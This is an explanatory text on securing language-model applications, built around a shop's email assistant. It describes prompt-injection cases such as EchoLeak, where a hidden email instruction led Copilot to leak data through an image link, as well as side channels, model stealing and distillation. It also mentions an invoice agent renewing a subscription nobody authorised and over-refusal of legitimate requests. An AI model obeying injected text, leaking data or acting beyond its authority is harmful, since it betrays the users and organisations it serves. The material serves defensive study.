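Every copy of a passage in the training data pushes a model's parameters in the same direction. In 2022, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found that models generated text that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as text that appeared once. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in a popular web dataset. They reported that models trained on deduplicated data, which has the extra copies removed, produced memorised text about a tenth as often.

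Email is full of duplicate text because each reply usually quotes the messages before it. If a customer's complaint leads to ten replies, the customer's address could appear in the shop's training data eleven times. Stripping out the quoted text before training is easy and loses almost no information. Even then, a model can memorise an unusual string that it has seen only once.

### Differential privacy

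Differential privacy does offer a guarantee. Let M be a training procedure with some randomness in it, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one example. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set S of possible trained models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

When ε and δ are small in differentially private training, removing any one training example barely changes the distribution of models that training could produce. An attacker therefore can't learn much about that example from the model, even with full access to its parameters and an attack that hasn't been invented yet.

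In differentially private training, the developer limits how far any one example can move the parameters at each step, then adds random noise. The noise also hides some of what the model is supposed to learn. In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters trained this way from scratch, with ε = 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google found no memorised text with the 50-token test, but judged that models trained privately are currently about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier.

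The guarantee also weakens when information repeats. For text that appears in k sequences, ε grows to kε. With ε = 2, the factor e^ε rises from about 7.4 for one sequence to about 485 million for ten, which is effectively no protection. Developers who use differential privacy therefore still need to remove duplicates. The guarantee covers only training, so it doesn't protect an address that the shop's application looks up and puts in the context window.

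### Leaked system prompts

Users can often get an assistant to print its system prompt. In February 2023, a student named Kevin Liu got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to reveal its instructions, including its internal code name, Sydney.

Natanzi and Tang advise developers to assume that outsiders can recover the prompt. The harm from a leak then depends on what the prompt contains. A leaked instruction to be polite is harmless, but if the shop's prompt told the assistant to offer £40 to anyone who complains twice, customers who learned this would complain twice to get the money. The payment software can apply such a rule without the rule being given to the model.

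### What encrypted traffic gives away

Many assistants send each answer a few tokens at a time so users can start reading at once. Encryption hides the words, but someone watching the network, such as an internet provider or another person on the same Wi-Fi, can still see the size and timing of each packet.

In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or used this information to train classifiers to recognise conversations about the legality of money laundering, and tested them on 28 commercial models. For many of the models, the classifiers identified 5% to 20% of these conversations with no false alarms, even when only one conversation in 10,000 was about that subject.

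Several providers, including OpenAI and Microsoft, responded by adding random text of varying length to each packet. Sending tokens in larger batches and inserting dummy packets also help, though none of these measures removes the signal completely. The shop can avoid most of the problem because its customers receive a finished email. If it rents its model, it can ask for each answer in one piece.

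### Recovering parameters from probabilities

Some services return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the answer. These probabilities help developers judge how confident the model was. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that they can also reveal part of the model.

In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of d internal numbers, h, by a matrix W that has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

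z = W h

The result z holds a score for every token, and the model turns these scores into probabilities. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and d is 2,048. The 100,000 scores can then vary in only 2,048 independent directions. An outsider who collects enough score lists will find that, after the first 2,048, each new one is a combination of earlier ones, which reveals d. The same lists also reveal W, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

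Services showed only the top few token probabilities, so the researchers used a setting that raises the scores of chosen tokens to reveal the others. Recovering W cost less than $20 for each of two small OpenAI models, and they estimated that recovering it for GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their services in response.

The attack reached only one layer, W. Exposing fewer probabilities makes such attacks harder, but it also removes a way for honest customers to check whether the provider is running the model they paid for.

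### Copying abilities through answers

Hiding a model's output probabilities does not prevent distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. Distillation originally trained the new model to match the older one's probabilities, but Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that developers now usually train on written answers. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model against the provider's terms is disputed.

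In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. OpenAI had made similar allegations to a US House committee earlier that month, according to Liu's *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (2026). In September, Anthropic attributed another 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

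Three US agencies then named six Chinese firms in a joint advisory. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations an attack on China's AI development. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) notes that distillation is not illegal, is common elsewhere, and cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do. The attributions come mostly from American companies and agencies with an interest in the outcome, and outsiders cannot inspect the account records behind them.

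Limits on each account do little against these campaigns. The 16 million exchanges were spread over 24,000 accounts, or about 670 each, which a busy customer could easily reach. Each request can also look innocent. Anthropic looks for many accounts sending near-identical requests about the same narrow skill, with shared payment methods or synchronised timing. Resellers make this harder by mixing such requests with ordinary customers' traffic.

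The model's reasoning is the most valuable text for a distiller because it shows how to reach an answer. Anthropic gives customers this reasoning only in encrypted form, and the customer's software sends it back with the next message so that the model can continue from it. A user could get the model to print the reasoning in plain text by editing the earlier part of the conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a fix in which the service returns an error if anything before the reasoning has changed. This also breaks some legitimate applications, such as those that shorten old messages to save money, so developers can choose to drop the reasoning and continue without it.

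Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the company's new methods have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. The company can measure only the distillation it recognises, so the true reduction could be smaller if some campaigns go undetected.

The US agencies also suggest secretly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that an ordinary customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. For a shop that rents its model, an error message would be much safer than a subtly wrong reply about a refund.

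### How an answer becomes an action

A language model only produces text. The danger depends on the program that receives it.

| Where the answer goes | What can go wrong | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | The browser runs code in the answer or loads an image from a stranger's server | Escape the text and restrict where images can come from |
| Database | The answer changes what a query does | Use a fixed query with blanks for the values |
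| Command line | The computer runs a command nobody wanted | Offer a few fixed commands and run them in isolation |
| Software project | A programmer or agent installs a package that the model invented | Install only from an approved list |

Escaping works on web pages much as it does in JSON. A browser displays an escaped "<" as an ordinary character and does not treat it as the start of code. The escaping has to suit the program that receives the text, because text made safe for a browser may still be dangerous in a database.

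This kind of failure can happen without an attacker. If the shop's assistant writes a database query to find orders for a customer called O'Brien, the apostrophe can end the name early and break the query. A parameterised query fixes this by making the database treat the name only as data. It does not help if the model writes the entire query, because the model then also chooses the operation. In that case, the shop should give the assistant a database account that can read the current customer's orders and do nothing else.

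A fixed format helps when the receiving software needs only a few values. The payment software could accept only an order number and an amount. This stops stray commands, but a correctly formatted refund request can still be for the wrong order.

### EchoLeak

An image on a web page can leak data because the browser has to request the image from a server. The web address in that request can contain extra text, which the server's owner can read. If an attacker gets an assistant to write an image link with private data in the address, the browser sends that data to the server as soon as it displays the answer, and the user sees at most a broken image.

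The security company Aim Security used this method in EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can read a company's emails and files. As Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe in *EchoLeak*, the attacker sent an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and put confidential details into an image address in its answer, without the employee having to click anything.

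Microsoft had defences against each step. A classifier screened incoming text for injections, but the email read like a normal business request. A filter removed outside links from answers, but missed one link format. The browser could load images only from approved addresses, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch pages from any address, so the attackers sent the data through it. A list of allowed destinations therefore doesn't prevent leaks if a service on it can pass data to other addresses.

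Aim Security reported the attack in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the details became public. Microsoft knew of no customer who had been attacked. The flaw's severity score was 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft's later changes reportedly include removing such links and images from outside content before Copilot reads it, and letting companies exclude outside emails altogether.

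Controls in the browser cannot stop every leak of this kind. In ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's research agent, the agent visited the attacker's address from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser and the company's monitoring might have recorded nothing. Clickable links can also leak information, though the victim has to click them. *Trust No AI* (2024) records that Amazon stopped displaying links in its Q assistant to deal with this problem.

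The furniture shop has the same weakness on its staff summary page. A fraudster's email could make the assistant add an image link containing another customer's address to a summary. When an employee next opened the page, their browser would send the address to the fraudster. Displaying summaries as plain text prevents this, though it also removes pictures and links, which the staff hardly need.

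### Packages that do not exist

Coding assistants sometimes recommend a software package that doesn't exist. An attacker who notices a recurring invented name can publish malware under it and wait for someone to install it. In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models on 576,000 pieces of code. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open models did not exist. Many of the invented names came up again when the researchers repeated the request, so an attacker can identify which names are worth registering.

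Those models are now old, and current ones may do better. Checking that a package exists is not enough, because the attacker may already have created it. A list of approved packages is safer, and a small shop's software needs few additions to that list.

### Email text that ran as code

Manus is an AI agent that can read a user's Gmail and run code. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how the security company Salt Labs got Manus to run code from an email. Manus recognised the first hidden instructions as malicious and warned the user. The researchers then disguised a harmless test program in an unusual form of JavaScript. The agent ran it on the server, apparently to decode it, and warned the user only afterwards.

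Salt Labs reported the flaw, and the attack no longer works. A filter that recognises this disguise would not help against a different one. Salt Labs concluded that security also has to cover what an agent does with its tools.

Running code in isolation limits the damage when a filter fails, as it does when a downloaded model file is malicious. The agent runs code in a temporary environment that has no passwords, no access to the user's other files and no network connection, then deletes the environment afterwards. The agent can keep its access to Gmail in a separate program that the code cannot reach. If a task needs the network, the developer can allow connections to one or two addresses after checking that they will not forward requests elsewhere.

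## Training and filtering to make the model resist attack

Isolation limits what a bad output can do. A developer can also try to prevent bad outputs by training the model on examples of attacks or screening the text that enters and leaves it.

An inventory of entry points shows where training examples are needed. The furniture shop already trains its model on old emails and the staff's replies. It could copy some of those emails, insert an instruction that no customer should give, and keep the original reply as the right answer. It could do the same with delivery notes, product sheets and customer notes, so that the model gets practice at ignoring such instructions in each place where outsiders can write.

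### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training, which researchers first developed for image classifiers, puts this idea into a formula. The developer looks for the parameters θ that achieve

min over θ of the average, over examples (x, y), of [ max over x′ in A(x) of L(θ; x′, y) ]

Here x is an ordinary input, y is the right response and L is again the loss, or error. A(x) is the set of altered inputs an attacker could make from x. The inner part finds the altered input on which the model does worst, and the outer part adjusts the model to do better on it.

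The developer has to choose A(x), since the mathematics doesn't determine it, and the choice amounts to a claim about who can write to which parts of the input. For the shop's email classifier, A(x) might contain every version of an email with up to two words replaced. For the assistant, it might contain every context window with extra text in the email body. If the developer forgets to include changes to delivery notes, the training won't prepare the model for attacks that use them.

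Nobody can search all possible texts for the most effective attack, so developers approximate it. The approach that needs the least compute is to insert attacks from a few fixed templates. *SecPO* (2026) instead searches for attacks during training. An attacking model proposes several injections for each example, a judging model scores how well each one works on the model at that point in training, and training uses the highest-scoring one. This took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors for a model with only 8 billion parameters.

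### Ranking instructions by their source

A model also needs a rule for resolving conflicts between instructions. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) borrowed one from operating systems, which give some programs more privileges than others. It proposed training models to defer to the more privileged source.

OpenAI's ranking now has four levels. The model provider's system message comes first, then the application developer's message, the user's message and finally tool results. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define it by working down the list. Let B₀ be all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the replies that satisfy the instructions at level i. Then

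Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one reply is in both

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

At the shop, the model gives customers short answers if they ask, because this does not conflict with the developer's rules, but it does not grant refunds that the rules forbid.

This definition, read literally, has a gap. If a product sheet contains an instruction to recommend the manufacturer's furniture polish, and no rule forbids that, the instruction is valid under the definition. The shop can close the gap with a rule that the assistant must never treat fetched text as instructions.

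The ranking also depends on correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that once an application marks text as privileged, the model's training gives that text more influence. If the shop passes whole emails to the model as user messages, anything a fraudster writes in an email gets a user's rank.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini to follow the ranking in three steps:

1. They wrote tasks with a high-priority rule that a short program can check, such as never revealing a certain PIN.
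2. For each task, an attacking model wrote a lower-priority message meant to break the rule, tried it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, and revised it until it ran out of attempts or chose to stop.
3. GPT-5-Mini answered the final message several times, the program marked the answers, and reinforcement learning made the passing answers more likely.

A model could score well on such tasks by refusing everything that mentions a password, so the researchers added harmless requests that looked forbidden and counted refusing them as a failure.

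Across 16 tests, the model followed the higher-ranked instruction in 94.1% of cases, up from 84.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model, the rate rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The model's general ability changed little, but its user preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

### Preference training against injections

*SecAlign* (2024) treats resistance to prompt injection as a preference the model can be trained on, like the human preferences used to train assistants. It needs no human raters, because the correct response follows from the rule that the model never obeys instructions found in data.

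The developer starts with an ordinary example, such as a request for a recipe and the word "omelette" as data. A program then inserts an unrelated question into the data, for instance about the origins of yoga. The preferred reply y₊ is the recipe, and the rejected reply y₋ is an answer about yoga. For the combined input x, training minimises

−log σ( β log [π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β log [π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)] )

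where π is the probability under the model in training and π₀ is the probability under the original model. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls as the recipe becomes more likely than it was originally and the yoga answer becomes less likely.

This method worked badly on agents. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied it to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, and the share of AgentDojo's simulated office tasks that the model completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. One reason was that the set A(x) covered the right entry point but always put the injection at the end of the data. The model learned to ignore whichever instruction came last, which in many agent tasks was the user's own request.

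Chen and colleagues moved about half of the injections to the beginning and trained the model on its own answers instead of an older model's. The new version completed 84.5% of the tasks, and a fixed attack succeeded in 1.9% of test cases, down from 14.7% with no defence. Only this model completed more tasks. For three others, the completion rate fell by about one or two percentage points.

A weakness remained in how this training grades replies. A model may answer the user's question properly and then obey the injection in its last sentence, and a single grade for the whole reply does not show which part was wrong. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, grade each token. The model in training replies to an input that contains an injection, while a frozen copy of the original model reads the same input without it. The grade for token zₜ is

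Aₜ = log π₀(zₜ | clean input) − log π(zₜ | attacked input)

where both probabilities also take account of the tokens already written. Words that belong to the user's task are likely under both, so training leaves them mostly alone. Words that obey the injection are very unlikely without it, so they get a low grade.

Peng and colleagues tested their method, SecOPD, with an adaptive attack, which is designed or adjusted to beat a particular defence. They trained a separate attacking model against each defended version of Qwen3.6-27B and gave it ten tries at each of 1,024 test cases. It succeeded at least once in 94.0% of cases against Meta-SecAlign and 9.0% against SecOPD. Average scores on ordinary tasks were the same as without a defence. The researchers expect stronger attacks to appear, and their method works only if the application marks which text to trust.

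### Many attacks, or many kinds of attack

Writing attacks by hand is slow, so developers use automated tools to collect them. In November, *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the tool that finds the most attacks is the best choice, using two existing tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, and a new one, also called PIPETTE.

The researchers used each tool to attack two small models on 560 practice tasks. They then trained the models on the successful attacks, either by reinforcement learning or by having them imitate correct actions, and tested them with three unfamiliar attacks on 40 AgentDojo cases. The percentages are the share of cases in which the most successful of the three attacks worked.

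| Model | Attack tool | Successful attacks collected | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | PIPETTE | 8,299 | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RL-Hammer | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PISmith | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PIPETTE | 2,112 | 10.0% | 5.0% |

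PISmith found more attacks than RL-Hammer but produced a weaker model in three of the four comparisons. With only 40 cases, each one counts for 2.5 percentage points. The largest gap is 19 cases against 11. The other three gaps are only one or two cases and could easily be chance.

PIPETTE's results are stronger evidence about variety. PIPETTE collected the most attacks and gave the lowest rates every time, so a large collection does no harm in itself. He and colleagues think the older tools find a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, and then repeat it in new words. Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that it could satisfy such a check by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

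PIPETTE looks at the technique. One language model describes how each successful attack redirects the agent, leaving out names and account numbers, and a program reduces the descriptions to a list of up to 32 basic techniques. Another model scores how fully the known techniques explain a new attack. The extra reward is

reward = success × (1 − share explained)

where success is 1 or 0. An attack that fails earns nothing extra, and neither does a rewording of a familiar trick. Nobody has checked these scores against human judgement, and He and colleagues do not claim that lack of variety is the only reason the older tools did worse. Google rewards new techniques in its automated attacks on Gemini 4 too, according to *AutoPI* (2026), but has not published figures on how many it covers.

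The full PIPETTE method also trains the agent to check, before it acts, whether the latest tool result contains an attempt to redirect it and whether each planned action serves the user's request. Attackers that could revise their text about 250 times still succeeded in up to 10% of the 40 cases. On GPT-OSS-20B, the most vulnerable of the three models in this test, the more effective attacker's success rate fell from 92.5% before the training to 10% after it. The same attacker succeeded against SecOPD in 30% of cases, so Peng and colleagues' 9.0% applies only to the attack and tests they used.

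He and colleagues chose the 40 cases because simple attacks had already worked on them, so attack success rates on typical tasks should be lower. But the attacker was a model with only 4 billion parameters, and a stronger one might do better. The training did little harm to performance on ordinary tasks. Qwen3-4B completed 61.86% of them before the training and 64.95% after, and the scores of the three other models rose or fell by about one point.

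### Filters and their two errors

A filter, or guard classifier, is a separate model that checks text going into or out of the main model and blocks anything that looks like an attack. Developers can add one without retraining the main model. An input filter at the shop might screen emails for hidden instructions, and an output filter might check replies for other customers' addresses.

Like the filters for training data and model files, a guard classifier misses some attacks and blocks some harmless text. The developer can make it stricter to catch more attacks, but it will then block more honest customers, such as someone who forwards a suspicious message and asks whether the shop sent it. Training a model to refuse requests involves the same trade-off. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in cybersecurity coding tests much more reliably than its predecessor,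 but also refuses more legitimate ones.

Filtering out an attack can also stop the agent from completing the user's task. He and colleagues tested PromptGuard, a widely used input filter, with attacks that imitate the markers between messages. The attacks succeeded 0.24% of the time, compared with 1.43% against PIPETTE. But PromptGuard discards the whole email or document that contains the attack, including any information the agent needs. The agent completed 16.19% of its tasks with PromptGuard, 31.90% with no defence and 58.10% with PIPETTE. An attacker could therefore stop the shop's assistant from using a document by adding a suspicious sentence to it.

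PromptGuard had no such drawback when there was no attack, and it completely stopped two kinds of injection. It helped much less against injections that named the right tools, which succeeded 31.19% of the time with the filter and 41.90% without it.

### Attackers who adapt

The main objection to all these defences is that they often fail when attackers adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

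The success rate of attacks against Meta-SecAlign on AgentDojo rose from 2% to 96%. It rose from as low as 1% to above 95% against two prompting defences, one that marks off part of the text and one that repeats the user's request. Attacks got past three of four filters more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. In a selection of scenarios, an automated attack succeeded in 69%, while the participants in a public competition together succeeded in all of them.

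Nasr and colleagues compare this with the history of image classifiers. Training classifiers on a fixed collection of attacks failed to protect them against new ones. Only training that searched for attacks as it went along gave real protection, and only against the kinds of attack it searched for. This supports the approach behind SecPO, but it also shows that a model can remain vulnerable to attacks left out of A(x).

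The tests gave attackers advantages that most criminals lack, including plenty of computing power and, in tests of filters, the score each attempt received. Security researchers still test this way because a defence that depends on attackers not knowing how it works fails once one of them finds out.

### What partial resistance is worth

Newer models do much better than these results might suggest, though attackers who keep trying still succeed more often. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a test by Gray Swan, a single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Schneier cited a rate of 2.0% with fifteen attempts for Claude Opus 5, which would be a large improvement if the two tests are comparable.

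Some of this progress comes from training models against attacks on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacking model to which the company's earlier models were highly vulnerable. OpenAI trained it against a range of defending models that were being trained at the same time. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which was trained against this attacker, failed a sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a test of direct injections. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol did far worse than Claude Opus 5 in the benchmark Schneier discussed.

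The same model can resist attacks well at one entry point and poorly at another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

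A safeguard like that makes an attack take more work, though it cannot protect a bank account on its own. If one email in 200 works, a fraudster has to write 200 on average to get the first refund, and the shop has many chances to notice. Nasr and colleagues also consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. The benefit shrinks once an attacker has found a message that works.

### What the impossibility results prove

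NIST's reference work on attacks also cites theoretical results that put limits on what any such defence can guarantee. In a well-known result of this kind, Wolf and colleagues (2023) treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. Training makes the bad part's share α very small but not zero. Suppose each sentence of a prompt is r times as likely under the bad part as under the good part. After n such sentences, the odds that the model continues in the bad way are

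odds = α / (1 − α) × rⁿ

If α is one in a million and r is 2, the odds are about even after 20 sentences and more than 1,000 to 1 after 30. If the bad part were a thousand times rarer, the attacker would need only about ten more sentences. Under these assumptions, training that makes a behaviour rare without removing it cannot rule out a prompt that brings it back.

The proof does not show how hard that prompt is to find, which is what the measured success rates reflect. It also only holds if the prompt can be long enough, so limiting the length of emails could help. And real models may not behave like a mixture of two fixed parts.

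Glukhov and colleagues (2023) found a similar limit for filters. No filter that judges each text by its meaning can catch every attempt to get forbidden content, because a user can ask for the content in a code that the filter cannot read, or ask for it in harmless-looking pieces and put them together later.

Both results concern the text a model reads and writes, so they do not apply to checks outside the model, such as the payment software's check on refunds.

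## Designing the surrounding system to limit the damage

A check in the payment software works even if a fraudster has complete control of what the model writes. Developers who want to limit damage aim for this kind of protection throughout a system. Dehghantanha advises operators to assume that a model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. A developer can then go through the inventory of entry points and ask what someone writing at each one could make the system do.

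OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) suggests finding the worst outcome an agent can bring about before someone or something else must make an independent decision. For the furniture shop's first version, that is a refund on every order in the database.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Under least privilege, each part of a system gets only the access its task needs. The shop's assistant deals with one customer at a time, so it doesn't need to be able to refund anyone else's order. Small differences between tools matter too. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving an agent a tool that can only search for files, because the standard command for finding files can also run code on them.

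The shop's assistant is a confused deputy, a program that can be tricked into misusing its authority. A fraudster who can't issue refunds can get the assistant to issue one, because the payment software checks only that the request came from the assistant. The usual repair is to tie each request to the customer it serves, so that the payment software checks whether that customer is entitled to the refund before issuing it.

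An agent can still misuse a permission that its task requires. In an example from OpenAI, an agent that pays invoices notices that a subscription is about to lapse and renews it. The supplier and the amount are within its limits, but nobody authorised it to enter into a contract.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick test for dangerous combinations. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

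- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person approving its actions. The shop's assistant has all three because it reads strangers' emails, looks up orders, and sends replies and refunds. The shop could remove the untrustworthy input by accepting emails only from people it knows, but the assistant would then be useless to new customers. Without access to orders or refunds, the assistant could answer only general questions. The shop could also have the assistant draft replies and refund requests for staff to approve.

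Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, objected that an agent with untrustworthy input and the power to change things can do harm even without access to private data. A Meta researcher replied that the property covering private data also covers any system that matters, so an agent without it can change only unimportant things. On this reading, the refund tool counts as a sensitive system even if the assistant never sees a customer's address. Meta also changed its label for combinations of two properties from "safe" to "lower risk".

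Meta says the rule doesn't cover misinformation, excessive privileges or an agent's own mistakes, so a false returns period in a product sheet could still mislead customers. The shop's saved notes are another difficulty, because an assistant that reads no emails today may still read a note based on yesterday's malicious email.

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from a stricter principle. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six patterns that follow this principle to different degrees:

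- Action selector: the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. It might choose between sending an order's status and sending a returns form.
- Plan then execute: the agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text. An injection can't add a call, but it can change the wording of an email that the plan already includes.
- Map-reduce: a separate model reads each document and returns something too simple to contain an instruction, such as yes or no. Another step combines the answers.
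- Dual LLM: one model plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text. Another reads the text but has no tools, and ordinary software passes its results along without showing them to the planner.
- Code then execute: the model writes a complete program for the task, which can call tools and use other models to read untrusted text.
- Context minimisation: the system removes the user's message once it has served its purpose. A customer's plea for a discount is then gone before the model writes the quote.

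One of their case studies is a furniture retailer's chatbot, for which they suggest the action selector and context minimisation. They assume that the retailer's documents are internal and carry little risk, which isn't true of a shop that pastes manufacturers' text into its documents. They also consider a classifier that blocks questions unrelated to furniture. It classifies the whole message at once, so an attacker could get an unrelated request through by adding a question about sofas.

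### How CaMeL works

Willison (2023) proposed the dual LLM pattern in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. Google DeepMind researchers later found a flaw in it. The model that reads untrusted text can't use tools, but it can return a false value, such as the attacker's email address, and the planner will use it. Their system, CaMeL, published in 2025, combines the pattern with a program that checks every step.

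Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the solution with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send Bob a reminder:

1. A privileged model sees only this request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, gets the address from it and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it as untrusted.
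3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter records that the address came from the email.
4. Before sending, the interpreter checks a policy that allows only trusted recipients. If Bob's address is on the user's list, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter asks the user.

An instruction in the email to forward the whole inbox has no effect, because the program contains no such step. A false address gets as far as the policy check. The labels follow a simple rule. If the program computes a value f from inputs x₁ to xₙ, then

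f(x₁, …, xₙ) is untrusted if any xᵢ is untrusted

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves, for a formal model of such designs, that changing untrusted data cannot change any value that is treated as trusted. The proof doesn't depend on how well the language models resist attack.

### Security, completed tasks and cost

In CaMeL's published results with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's simulated office tasks, no attacks succeeded, while 57.7% succeeded against the undefended model. When there was no attack, CaMeL completed 53.6% of tasks, down from 83.0% without the defense, according to Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) in *Indirect Prompt Injections*. Under attack, CaMeL completed slightly more tasks than the undefended model, 54.5% against 50.0%. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) and *ConfGuard* (2026) cite higher completion rates for CaMeL, 67% and 77% respectively, perhaps because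 they refer to other models or versions.

CaMeL's zero successful attacks on the benchmark are, on their own, weak evidence that it is secure. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also got zero by having a language model clean each tool result, a version that completed 74.1% of tasks, and they concluded that the benchmark's attacks are too weak. CaMeL's guarantee is a better argument for it because the guarantee also covers attacks nobody has tried, whereas a model that cleans text can be fooled.

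CaMeL's usefulness depends on the model that writes the programs. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) compared several defences in which a model writes something and ordinary code enforces or checks it. It tested them on 15 open models, 13 of which had 12 billion parameters or fewer.

| Defence | What the model writes | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tokens per task |
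|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 59.4% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | A list of permitted actions | 43.8% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | A map of planned tool calls | 40.1% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | A planned sequence and a checklist | 35.7% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | A program | 24.9% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | A plan | 28.1% | 0 | 17,100 |

A mistake in a list of permitted actions can let an attack through, whereas a mistake in a CaMeL program usually just stops the task. One model failed to produce a working program 68% of the time. CapLite, Xu and colleagues' own design, takes its rules from the tools' descriptions, so the model can't write bad ones. It allows a change only if the user's request or a later confirmation states whom and what the change affects, such as the recipient and the amount.

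*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on professional tasks that several agents carry out together. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when a document shows that it is necessary, but a CaMeL agent can't unless its program already provides for that step.

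The choice of policy also affects how many tasks an agent completes. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared two policies that both kept the attack success rate below 1%. Agents completed 62.5% of tasks under a policy that checks where each value came from, and 33.2% under a stricter one that blocks important actions once the agent has read untrusted text. With only AgentDojo's built-in defence, they completed 83.7%.

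### What CaMeL leaves open

CaMeL trusts the user's request. Tallam and Miller object that someone can trick a user into pasting an attacker's text. An organisation also has to write a policy for each tool and keep it up to date, which becomes a large job with hundreds of tools.

An attacker can still influence what happens inside the permitted program. If the program summarises an email, the summary may be false. If it takes one of two branches depending on the email, the attacker can choose the branch. Longer programs give the attacker more such choices. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for operating a computer through its screen averaged 213 lines and about 24 branches that depended on a model's judgement, compared with 52 lines and two such branches for AgentDojo tasks.

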